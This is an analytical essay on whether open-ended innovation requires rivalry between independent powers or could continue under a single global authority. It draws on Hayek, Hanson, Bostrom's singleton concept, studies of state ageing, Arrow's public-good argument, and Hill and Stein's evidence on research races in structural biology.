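# Whether open-ended innovation requires competition or can thrive under coordination

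## What open-ended innovation, competition and a singleton are

Biological evolution has produced new kinds of organism for about four billion years, and most scientists believe that it is still doing so. Technology has followed a similar pattern for a much shorter time, with inventions making further inventions possible and no known end to the process. Researchers call such a process open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new kinds of things instead of settling into repetition. In both cases the new things came from many independent units, such as species, firms and states, often acting at one another's expense and with nobody in charge of the whole.

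Suppose a single authority governed all of humanity and had no independent rivals, whether foreign states, space colonies beyond its reach or companies able to defy it. Scientists and engineers would keep their laboratories and training. After a thousand years, would they still be producing new kinds of machines, medicines and theories, or only variations on the old ones?

This is a question about capacity. Whether endless novelty is good is a separate question, since a society can produce new things that don't improve people's lives. Early farming is an example, as described in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The case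 is evidence that competition between communities can spread a new way of life, though it did not make the people who lived that way better off.

### Open-endedness

The term "open-ended" comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers study life by building life-like processes in software, hardware or chemistry. Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, informally defined evolution as open-ended when "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". Most artificial systems soon reach a nearly stable state and then produce nothing qualitatively new. Taylor described success as a simulation so interesting that the researcher is unwilling to turn it off, and in 2015 he knew of none.

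Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, widened the idea of open-endedness to any process with ongoing creative production of novelty, whether or not it is biological or Darwinian. This definition includes technology and does not require rivalry. Their first category of open-endedness is the ongoing generation of "interesting" new kinds of entities and interactions. They admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but keep it because the category would otherwise be too broad. For example, Hintze, a contributor to the same journal issue, built a very simple system that endlessly generates new entities, all different but statistically much the same.

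Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to replace the vague word with something measurable. They imagine an observer who watches a system put out a sequence of artifacts (organisms, papers, aircraft designs) and who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

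- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Freeze the observer's knowledge at any point, and there is always something further on that is harder to predict.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Pick any artifact, and studying more of what came before it makes it easier to predict.

E is the expected value, which averages out chance. Their informal example is a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but at each stage the earlier papers help with the later ones.

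Random noise shows why novelty in the everyday sense is not enough for open-endedness. A screen of a hundred pixels, each black or white at random, has about 10³⁰ possible frames, so at fifty frames a second it will almost certainly never repeat a frame in a human lifetime. But an observer soon learns that each pixel is a coin toss, and there is nothing more to learn. From then on no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the novelty condition fails. Hughes and colleagues add a variant in which someone keeps switching the screen to an arbitrary new kind of noise. The switches surprise the observer, but earlier kinds of noise don't help predict the next one, so the learnability condition fails instead.

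Some older definitions miss this. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several, including one from the biologists Maynard Smith and Szathmáry that requires the number of possible types to far exceed the number of individuals. The hundred-pixel screen meets that definition if it is taken literally. The paper also reports that the field has no agreed quantitative measure of open-endedness, so when someone claims that a system is open-ended, it is usually necessary to ask which test they used.

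The problem also appears outside toy examples. *TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a world of language-model agents that leave written artifacts. Some conditions produced more novelty than others, but the extra novelty was mostly noise. The paper reports a complexity score of 0.73 for artifacts in the Creative condition, against 0.63 and 0.60 in two conditions with higher novelty rates. The score is weak evidence on its own because one of its four components is how unpredictable the text is to a language model, and gibberish scores high on that. Lineage is better evidence. In the high-novelty conditions, later artifacts mostly did not build on earlier ones.

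Both conditions in the definition by Hughes and colleagues depend on who is watching and for how long. A stream of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse cannot learn from it and a sufficiently advanced alien finds nothing new in it. Their example for time is AdA, an agent that trains on a vast range of simulated tasks. Its behaviour keeps surprising people for about a month of training, then levels off because the task space and the agent's network are both limited. They would call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of a month. For the question about a world without rivals, the sensible observer is a human with libraries and colleagues, and the horizon is at least centuries, so a burst of invention in the first fifty years would tell us little.

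Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a stream can be novel and learnable without anyone getting better at anything. Their definition is about an environment, and it counts only information that pays. They work with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward that depends on facts it does not know. For each level of expected reward ρ they define the bit-equivalent, the least information about the environment that would let an agent choose actions earning ρ on average:

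B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ,

where θ stands for the unknown facts and I is mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. An environment is open-ended if some agent can push up the bit-equivalent of the rewards it earns in proportion to time, without levelling off.

An endless supply of unrelated options is not open-ended on this definition. If the agent has infinitely many options whose values are unrelated, the bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. After a million trials, that comes to about twenty bits, enough to identify one item in a list of a million.

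The environment that passes has more structure. Each action is a finite selection from an endless list of components, and each component adds a fixed unknown amount to the reward. Most components lower the reward, but roughly one in six raises it, and because the effects add up, an agent can keep a good component in every later combination. An agent that restricts itself to a fixed number of components reaches a limit on its performance, which it can avoid by widening its range on a suitable schedule. A version whose only outcomes are success and failure also passes, so rewards don't need to grow without limit.

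The definition has not yet been extended beyond bandit problems, where the world neither changes nor responds to what the agent does. It also needs a single measure of reward fixed in advance, which is hard to specify for the whole history of technology. The observer's version is therefore easier to apply when comparing social orders. Zhu and Van Roy's result is still a useful check on that version, because it shows that new things must connect with earlier ones in a way that makes something possible.

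### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines his term "singleton" as a world order with just one "decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The opposite is a multipolar world like today's, with several independent powers and no authority above them.

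A singleton need not be a government in the ordinary sense. Even a government of the whole planet would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. He also includes a moral code that everyone follows, if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. Such a code could spread because its followers must favour one another, which makes joining worthwhile. A world where all advanced cultures had come to hold the same basic values would also count.

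All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race, but they need not have much else in common. Bostrom stresses that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain many independent agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does, and could even deliberately encourage variety. A machine singleton might do no more than enforce a few background conditions, and its inhabitants might hardly notice it from day to day. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would have the rigidity and lack of imagination that people associate with large bureaucracies.

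So the definition specifies a singleton's abilities but very little of its behavior. A singleton could halt a line of research everywhere, but whether it would depends on its aims and its constitution. The dictatorship and the unobtrusive machine might differ more from each other in this respect than either does from some present-day states.

### Four things called competition

Agmon and Bagg, writing about antitrust policy, remark that people rarely examine the word "competition", even in disputes where everyone claims to promote it. In the dispute over open-ended innovation, the word covers at least four things, each of which can occur without the others.

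External rivalry is a contest between units that no common authority can end. States in a multipolar world are the standard case, and the spread of farming and most of biological evolution also happened this way. Bostrom writes that when a state stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may move to them, their technology may filter in, and their example may inspire its reformers. The last two effects require no contest, only another society, even a friendly one, that made its own decisions. An argument that innovation needs rivals may therefore show only that it needs independent neighbours.

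Internal competition takes place under an authority that sets the rules and could end the contest. Assadi distinguishes competition that some actor set up deliberately, for a purpose, from competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions that served no coherent purpose. Businesses can compete for customers, and politicians for votes, within a world that someone has chosen. The distinction also depends on scale. Two carmakers in one country compete under its laws, but if either can move its factories abroad, the government can end the contest only within its borders. Nobody can move outside a singleton's jurisdiction, so any contest there continues only because the singleton runs it or allows it.

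Selection is any process that keeps some variants and drops others, and it does not require competition. Taylor notes that selection pressure can come from competition for a limited resource or from environmental conditions. A hard frost kills the less hardy seedlings, and would do so even if each grew alone in its own field. An engineer who tests ten alloys and keeps the one that does not crack is selecting in the same way. Even adaptive pressure may be unnecessary, if Packard and colleagues are right that novelty search, an algorithm that rewards a candidate only for differing from earlier ones, produces ongoing novelty without such pressure.

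Finally, there is the freedom to try something without asking permission, which the economist Friedrich Hayek tied closely to competition. His 1946 lecture *The Meaning of Competition* rejected the textbook model of "perfect competition" in favour of the word's ordinary meaning, free competition in the traditional sense. Someone can build an unwanted machine in a garage without a rival, as long as nobody is both able and willing to forbid it. A permissive singleton could grant this freedom to everyone, while a multipolar world in which each state strictly licensed its inventors would have plenty of external rivalry but very little of this freedom.

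*Two Concepts of Competition* (2022) draws a distinction from political theory that helps show how freedom and rivalry get mixed up. Parallel competition gives each competitor a separate pathway, and its benefit is the sum of their separate efforts. Friction competition works through a clash between competitors. Agmon and Bagg compare sprinters in their lanes with boxers, and give the adversarial courtroom as a case of useful friction, since each side exposes weaknesses in the other's claims. A sprint without a prize or ranking would still have lanes, which protect each runner's freedom to try, but boxing requires an opponent. If innovation is more like sprinting, rivals matter mainly because they spur effort. If it is more like a trial, they also contribute directly by exposing weaknesses in each other's ideas.

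Much of the disagreement over singletons depends on which of these meanings of competition a writer has in mind. A writer who says that innovation needs competition, meaning external rivalry, rules out an innovative singleton by definition. If the writer means the freedom to try, the claim rules out innovation under only some singletons. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, treats competition as a procedure for discovering facts that would otherwise stay unknown or at least unused, but one could credit the discovery to rivalry, selection or freedom.

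The evidence has the same ambiguity. In *Will World Government Rot?*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson worries that global governance could decay once the threat of external competition weakens. His examples of systems that keep innovating include the biosphere and industries with many diverse firms. The biosphere has no authority above it, but the firms compete under the law of some state, and a singleton could have industries like that too. So a finding that many firms innovate more than a few is, by itself, a finding about internal competition. It becomes a case against a singleton only with evidence that an authority without rivals would fail to keep such industries going.

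## The case that innovation needs rivals: Hayek and Hanson

Anyone who thinks that a world without rivals would stop inventing has to explain what rivals provide that a capable authority could not. Friedrich Hayek argues that competition brings out knowledge that nobody could have gathered or foreseen. Robin Hanson argues that coordinated systems become rigid as they age, so progress depends on new systems replacing old ones.

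### Hayek's argument from knowledge

Hayek was writing against central planning, at a time when economists disagreed about whether a socialist state could work out what to produce without market prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge needed to find the best use of resources exists only in scattered pieces, incomplete and often contradictory, held by separate people. If one mind knew what everyone wanted, what resources existed and what people could make from them, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic.

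Hayek argued that every economy involves planning, and that the dispute is about who should do it. Central planning puts the whole economy under one plan, while competition divides the planning among many separate people. Which works better depends on which makes fuller use of what people know. Hayek conceded that for scientific knowledge a well-chosen body of experts might be in the best position, though someone would still have to choose the experts. His argument is about everyday knowledge of particular times and places. For example, a shipper earns a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers, and an estate agent by knowing of short-lived opportunities. A planner can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine what to do with them.

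Decisions therefore have to rest with the person on the spot, who knows little about the rest of the economy and relies on prices for that information. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users cut back without needing to know which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to people who never hear of the original cause.

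All of this concerns knowledge that somebody already has. An economy could be excellent at moving tin to its best use and still never produce a new alloy. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek went further and treated competition as a way of finding things out:

1. If anyone knew all the facts that economists call "data", competition would be a wasteful way of adjusting to them. Nobody would hold a race, an examination or a poetry contest if they knew the winner in advance.
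2. So competition is valuable only where its results are unpredictable, and on the whole different from anything that someone could have deliberately aimed at.
3. Its benefits must therefore come partly through disappointment, since some people's plans have to fail.
4. Nobody can check how well it works in the cases that matter. To know what share of the discoverable facts a market had found, an observer would need a list of them, and an observer with the list would not need the market.

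Hayek accepted the fourth point and compared it to science, whose methods are also supported only by having done better than the alternatives. The only test he allowed was to compare whole societies, and he thought the history of civilization strongly favored competition. He asserts this in the lecture without making the comparison.

Schmidtchen and Kirstein, in *Wettbewerb als Entdeckungsverfahren* (the German title of Hayek's lecture), reject the claim that Hayek's theory is untestable. They argue that one can predict the pattern of a competitive outcome without predicting the specific result, and give a classroom auction as an example. Hayek had also allowed for predictions of patterns, and for tests in artificial situations where the observer knows all the facts beforehand, but he thought such tests would be of little interest. For innovation, I think he was right, because an auction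 can show that traders find a price the experimenter could have calculated, but not that they would invent something the experimenter hadn't thought of.

Hayek's one permitted test requires at least two societies, which is a problem for a singleton. People in a singleton could compare its regions with one another, or the present with the past. But if inventiveness faded slowly everywhere, they would have no outside society from which to learn what they were missing.

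### Competing firms or competing sovereigns

Hayek said in the lecture that he did not wish to discuss competition's role in technological progress. This omission is Witt's main complaint in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (working paper 2011, final version 2013). He distinguishes situational knowledge, such as which plans will work at current prices, from technological knowledge about new products and methods. Hayek's discovery procedure finds situational knowledge, but technological knowledge probably matters more in the long run.

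Witt also explains how price competition leads to innovation, a step that Hayek left out. Price competition reduces profits, and firms that are used to earning profits look for ways to restore them. A new product restores profits until others imitate it, and then the search starts again. In terms Witt borrows from systems theory, price competition is negative feedback, which stabilizes an economy, while innovation is temporary positive feedback that disrupts it.

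The number of competitors may matter too, apart from how hard each one tries. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure: Schumpeter Meets Hayek in a Model of Innovation* (Bento 2013) models firms that don't know which direction of innovation is best, so more innovations raise the expected value of the best one. As an illustration, if each attempt has a value drawn at random between 0 and 1, a single attempt is worth 0.5 on average, the best of three 0.75, and the best of nine 0.9. But this calculation doesn't require the attempts to be rivals. Nine teams working for one agency would do just as well if their approaches were equally independent, though they might well not be.

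Witt's main objection is that competitive discovery also does harm. New products ruin some firms and workers, and nobody can buy insurance against an invention that doesn't exist yet. Some innovations also damage people who had no part in them. His example is chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers adopted as cheap refrigerants and spray-can propellants. Scientists discovered that these gases were depleting the ozone layer only years after they had come into wide use. Governments can't solve this with a tax on harmful inventions, since "what cannot be predicted cannot be taxed, traded, or prohibited". They must either let innovators impose unknown risks on others or protect others so strictly that they in effect prohibit major innovations.

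None of this shows that competition produces less novelty, but it matters politically because people who stand to lose from inventions may try to stop them. Witt expects democratic majorities to accept innovation while voting for transfers to the losers, and he notes that the complete bans in history came from undemocratic societies, such as those where medieval guilds protected their members. In a multipolar world, a ban in one state leaves inventors elsewhere free to continue, whereas a singleton's ban would apply everywhere. A singleton could have withdrawn ozone-damaging gases worldwide as soon as the damage came to light, but it could use the same power to end a useful line of research.

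A larger gap in the case against a singleton is that the competitors Hayek describes all live under a common legal order. He wanted public power to protect individuals from the pressure of society, and he thought only private property and the rule of law could achieve this. A world republic could in principle provide both. The tin market would work the same way under one government as under many, and arguably better without tariffs. In his two essays, Hayek opposes an authority that directs the economy by a single plan, and a singleton need not do that.

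Late in his career, Hayek proposed that groups with different rules of conduct compete, and that groups whose rules favour extended markets gain wealth and population and so win out. Witt separates this theory from Hayek's argument about knowledge. If the theory is right, societies discover the rules themselves by competing, and a singleton would cut that process off. Witt reports that the theory has met considerable opposition and that Hayek left it sketchy. The case for rival sovereigns depends on this theory, which is a much weaker foundation than Hayek's argument about prices.

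Another argument in Hayek's lecture might also apply to governments. Hayek says that habits change only when people willing to experiment can make it necessary for others to imitate them, which he calls "a kind of impersonal coercion". He was writing about individuals within poor countries, whose neighbours might otherwise block anything new. But a ministry that sees a better patent system abroad can also ignore it for decades if countries with bad systems face no consequences. This extends Hayek's point and would need its own historical evidence.

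### Hanson's argument from decay

In *Will World Government Rot?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledges the recognized benefits of global governance, such as suppressing wars and dealing with carbon emissions, but raises a risk he thinks the literature has neglected. A world government might decay and die, as some systems do, instead of accumulating innovations over time.

Hanson's clearest case of decay is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, usually haphazardly, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then takes more work, so the program changes less. Reorganizing the code can restore some flexibility for a while, but programmers nearly always end up discarding a large system and writing a new one. Hanson says legal systems also become more complex and resistant to change. The emperor Justinian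 had Roman law simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. I think this example partly favours a singleton, since Justinian reformed the law from the top, although the code's later spread depended on conquest.

The rest of his evidence is uneven. Hanson cites *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which found that a firm's risk of dying does not depend on its age. This is awkward for his claim that firms rot, because one theory the paper tests is that firms accumulate rules and stale relationships until they become fragile, and if so, old firms should die faster. He supports the claim with other research showing that older firms grow more slowly. He also cites studies in which innovation drops sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. Nuclear power is his example of strong, globally coordinated regulation driving up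 costs and curtailing an industry. It is his closest example to a worldwide authority, but it is only one industry, and people who feared accidents may have been willing to pay for the extra caution.

Hanson leaves open whether a world authority would decay or keep innovating. His cases roughly suggest that the systems that decay are mostly single structures whose parts have come to depend on one another, while those that keep innovating are populations whose members can fail separately. For example, individual organisms die while the biosphere carries on, and an industry outlives its firms. By that rule the singleton's own government would decay, since by definition nothing can replace it against its will. The society beneath it could still keep innovating if firms, universities and cities were free to fail and start again. Hanson asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular,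 with few dependencies, would be enough to prevent decay.

His own list includes an exception to this rule. A species is a population, yet he suggests that most species adapted to stable environments slowly rot, and that the few adapted to varied and changing ones eventually outweigh them. A singleton that ended war and invasion would make its institutions' environment more stable, which might be a reason to expect even a loosely organized singleton to decay, although his claim about species is tentative.

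Having separate states also does not guarantee that they will try different policies. Hanson thinks that policy on medicine, finance, aviation and several other fields has already converged worldwide, because policymakers belong to an increasingly integrated elite and hesitate to depart from its consensus. A multipolar world with such uniform policies might try fewer things than a singleton whose regions had different laws.

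### Do states age?

After publishing the essay, Hanson added a reference to *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). The paper applied survival analysis, a method for studying how the risk of death in organisms or failure in machines changes with age, to 324 premodern states. The risk of a state ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. If states did not age, the risk would be the same for a state two hundred years old as for one twenty years old. In humans, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's press release on the study, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

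*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports similar results from a second dataset, which covers 291 polities. So the pattern probably does not come from one team's choice of states, although the two datasets share some sources.

The study's main dataset counts several kinds of change as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024), a description by one of the study's authors, includes full collapses, changes of political form such as Rome's move from republic to empire, and shifts of dynasty in China through coups. A new ruling family may leave the country's workshops and schools much as they were, and Kemp hopes to separate collapses from changes of elite in future versions. A stricter version of the dataset, described by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counts only losses of sovereignty lasting more than 25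 years. Kemp also mentions an earlier study of 42 empires by Arbesman, which found no ageing. I would give that study less weight because it was smaller and stopped at 600 CE, but it shows that the result depends on the sample.

Scheffer and colleagues list possible causes of ageing in states: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions. Increasing complexity is close to Hanson's account of software. But a list of start and end dates can't show which of these causes was at work, or measure invention. A state might be inventive until the year it is conquered, or spend three peaceful centuries inventing nothing.

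The larger difficulty is that most of these states had rivals, and conquest was one of the ways they ended. The study therefore can't compare ageing with and without external rivalry. If old states became fragile despite having rivals, then rivalry did not prevent individual states from ageing, and at most it replaced old states with new ones.

A simulation comes somewhat closer to the missing comparison. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* models agrarian states in the Old World. In the standard runs, about 30% of states collapse from within, while neighbours annex others. The very largest empires, which have few rivals able to invade them, all collapse from within, and they do not last correspondingly longer. However, the model assumes that states collapse because their population grows until there are too few elite positions to go round. That may be true of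 farming empires, but the result tells us little about an industrial society with falling birth rates, and it again concerns survival rather than invention.

### When governance works too well

Hanson's rot argument is about governments that function badly, but in *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, he worries about governments that function well. He suggests that for most of history, governments were bad at running most areas of life, so they left those areas to competition between many units, which drove cultural evolution. More competent governance lets a society function with much less competition. Selection among cultures then weakens, and customs can drift into dysfunction without anything to correct them.

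Hanson has a personal stake in the problem because he invented futarchy, a proposed form of government in which betting markets guide policy towards an agreed measure of success. He expects that if it worked as well as he hopes, organizations would grow larger and a world government might follow. He also thinks futarchy is the most promising cure for cultural drift, provided people aim it at the right goals.

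His conclusion is more optimistic than the title suggests. Places that used strong governance to pursue maladaptive goals would decline faster, and places that used it well could reverse their decline. He writes that this wider variation would be highly adaptive in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But this conclusion assumes several separately governed places. A single worldwide government would make one choice of goals, and if it chose badly, there would be no better-governed neighbour to take over.

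"Adaptive" here has its biological meaning, roughly that a society survives and spreads, which is different from being inventive. A culture with large families and no laboratories could do well by that standard, at least for a time. So even if Hanson is right that competent governance weakens cultural selection, it takes a further argument to show that the selection he wants to preserve favours cultures that keep producing new things.

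### What a failing singleton would lack

Nick Bostrom, who thinks it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton, concedes an important part of the case for rivals. He writes that if a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". In a divided world, rivals can overtake a stagnating state, its people can emigrate, and better-run societies can set an example, but these correctives would not operate in a bad singleton.

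A singleton has no independent rivals by definition. But emigration and learning from example don't require a contest, so a singleton could preserve both by letting its regions govern themselves differently, as Bostrom suggests a good one might.

But a society needs the correctives most when its central authority is bad, and a bad authority has the least reason to preserve them. It could close the internal borders, or impose one set of laws on every region because comparisons had become embarrassing, and nobody outside could object. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind-control technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable by preventing internal challenges. If so, a stagnant singleton need not fail as premodern states did. Those states tended to become more fragile over their first two centuries, and their failures made room for successors.

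## The case that coordination can do as well or better

People who think a coordinated world could match or beat a divided one usually point first to how rivalry hinders research. Rivals have little incentive to produce knowledge that anyone can use, and they put some of their effort into repeating one another's work or hiding their own. Hayek's argument about prices does not rebut this, because he set technological progress aside.

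### Knowledge as a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who haven't paid. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that competitive markets underinvest in research because knowledge has much the same properties.

Telling someone a fact takes little effort, so the best use of a discovery is to give it to everyone who could use it. But an inventor who gives it away earns nothing, and charging for it excludes some people who could have used it. Knowledge is also awkward to sell, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Arrow gives the example of someone who finds, after elaborate tests, that a metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who used the metal for that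 reason would owe the discoverer something, as would anyone whom the result prompted to test related metals and anyone who benefited from those later tests. No workable patent system could keep track of all this.

Research is also risky, and insurance against failure would weaken a firm's motive to succeed. A large company can run many small projects and let the successes pay for the failures, but Arrow considered this only a partial solution. He expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. A firm profits from such results only if it keeps them from others, which slows other researchers down.

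The economist Richard Nelson had published a similar argument in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he still thought that the results of basic research should be open to all, but he corrected his earlier assumption that nobody could patent them. His example is a patent that covered both an antibody that recognizes a molecule on the surface of stem cells and other antibodies that recognize the same molecule, so the holder in effect owned the molecule. Nelson wrote that some patent holders had used their control of key science to keep competing researchers out.

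Arrow's remedy was for governments, or other bodies that don't depend on profit, to pay for research. Existing states already do this, so his argument does not by itself favour a singleton. It would if states underfund research for roughly the same reason firms do. A country that pays for basic physics bears the whole cost, while every country can use the results, so each has some reason to let the others pay. A world authority would take into account the benefits to all countries. Arrow did not extend his argument this way, and the extension is weaker than the original because rival states also pay for research to beat one another, most of all in wartime.

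Nelson's later views complicate the case for coordination further. He came to see technological progress as an evolutionary process in which many efforts compete and people find out only afterwards which were best. Even where the science is strong, he argued, researchers disagree about the best way forward, and fast progress needs "many minds and competing ideas". So the public-good argument supports shared funding and open results, but not having one body choose what to investigate.

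### Secrecy and racing

Arrow also argued that research should start with many approaches, because nobody knows at first which is most promising, and drop the weaker ones as results come in. Each decision should draw on everything that anyone has learned, so information has to flow freely between projects. Arrow thought this was incompatible with a completely decentralized market. A firm that has spent two years on a dead end has little reason to tell its rivals, who may then spend two years on the same one.

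Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how racing affects the quality of research in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field's public archive, the Protein Data Bank, scores each structure on objective measures of accuracy. They studied 20,434 structures, each the first deposited for its protein. They defined a project's potential as the number of citations they predicted its structure would attract, using only facts that researchers could have known in advance, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

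They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, from a base of about 6%. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the resulting protein structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

High-potential proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Controlling for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size does not capture every kind of difficulty. So Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded consortia whose mission was to deposit a wide variety of structures for others to use. These groups published only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had much less reason to race. The quality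 of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. If competition explains the difference between the two groups, racing lowers the quality of high-potential structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports the same conclusion. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival team was very probably working on the same thing expected to submit a paper in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers, although only about 8% of those contacted completed the survey.

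Other teams eventually deposited better versions of many rushed structures, closing about three quarters of the quality gap. But improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. In Hill and Stein's example, a team could spend a year reaching a resolution of 2.5 ångströms (lower is better), or rush and reach 3.0 in six months. If it rushed, a second team would then need a full year to reach 2.5, so the field would spend eighteen months on twelve months' work. Assuming a typical structure costs $120,000 to replicate, Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3 to $6.6 billion redoing rushed work since 1971. With a wider range of cost estimates, the figure is $1.5 to $8.8 billion.

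Hill and Stein treat the structural-genomics groups as a rough stand-in for a social planner who cares about knowledge and not about who gets credit for it. For novelty, the groups' choice of proteins may matter more than their accuracy. In this case, the coordinated researchers studied neglected areas, while the competing ones concentrated on popular areas. The median protein the groups solved had no earlier papers about it, compared with three for other laboratories. The groups were trying to cover the whole range of protein shapes, and this made later structures easier to solve.

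However, the groups were several consortia in different countries, working alongside many ordinary laboratories, so we can't infer from their record what a field would look like if they ran all of it. Protein structures are also an unusually well-mapped set of problems. Hill and Stein expect their model to apply less where researchers disagree about which projects are promising or are trying to open new lines of inquiry, as open-ended innovation requires.

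Racing can also make people work harder and disclose results earlier, and the losers' work is not all wasted. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost a race to publish were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though winners received more attention. Some of the secrecy can also be remedied without a single authority. After a campaign by the Protein Data Bank in 1998, the US National Institutes of Health and the journals *Nature* and *Science* began requiring researchers to deposit their structures before publication, and other journals soon followed.

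### What a secure agency could afford

A state in a contest has to give priority to spending that helps before its rival can strike. A singleton, which by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy, has no such deadline, so it could fund work that benefits only people several generations away. Suppose a project produces its benefits after a hundred years, and its funder has a 1% chance of losing power each year. The probability that the funder will still be in power is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the probability is about 90%, so a funder that cared about the distant future would value the project almost two and a half times as highly at the lower risk. Security alone would not make a funder care about the distant future, however.

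Bostrom lists four problems that may be impossible to solve while many independent powers exist at the top level:

- Arms races, which could cause enormous destruction or even extinction, and which are costly even if war never comes.
- A race to colonize space that would burn up resources open to whoever arrived first. Here Bostrom relies on a model by Robin Hanson.
- Extreme inequality, if one state or small group gained a decisive technological lead and used it to harm everyone else or take their resources. Such a group might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom thinks that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.
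- Evolution towards terrible outcomes, for example through competition that selects against everything but growth. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

The inequality problem concerns who benefits from technology more than how much of it there is. Arms races matter more for innovation, because a sufficiently destructive war would end it altogether, and preparing for one uses up scientists and money that could go to other research. Bostrom also acknowledges that some singletons would be heavily burdened by extra layers of bureaucracy. He thinks that whether the gains from coordination would outweigh this burden depends on the kind of singleton and how serious the coordination problems are.

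A singleton would not necessarily use its savings for research. In a mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the singleton hypothesis did not specify what a singleton would be efficient for. An authority that can stop an arms race could put the freed resources into physics or monuments.

### Ten lines of research and five teams

A hypothetical example shows how much coordination can gain from avoiding duplication, and how it can lose. Suppose five teams are available to work on a problem with ten possible lines of research, exactly one of which will succeed, and nobody knows which.

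If a coordinator assigns the five teams to five different lines at random, they cover half the possibilities and have a 50% chance of success. If the teams instead choose independently at random, each has a 90% chance of missing the right line, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The difference is due entirely to duplication, since the independent teams cover only 4.1 lines on average and have about a 30% chance of all picking different ones.

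The gap widens if the teams get a second try. The coordinator sends them to the five untried lines and is certain to succeed. Independent teams that keep their failures secret can each avoid only their own first choice. If they publish their failures, they can avoid every line already tried, but they may still duplicate one another's second choices.

| Arrangement | Success after one round | Success after two rounds |
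|---|---|---|
| Coordinator assigns different lines | 50% | 100% |
| Independent teams, failures published | 41% | 77% |
| Independent teams, failures secret | 41% | 67% |

So openness alone, which rivals can sometimes agree on, recovers some of what they lose through secrecy. Duplication is also less wasteful if a team can fail on the right line, because a second team on that line may succeed where the first failed. If a team that picks the right line succeeds only half the time, the coordinator's first-round chance of success falls to 25%, only slightly above the independent teams' chance of about 23%.

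Suppose the coordinator funds only lines it believes in instead of choosing at random. Assuming again that a team on the right line always succeeds, the coordinator's chance of success in the first round is the chance that it funded the right line. Good judgement can raise this far above 50%, but if the chance falls below 41%, the uncoordinated teams do better.

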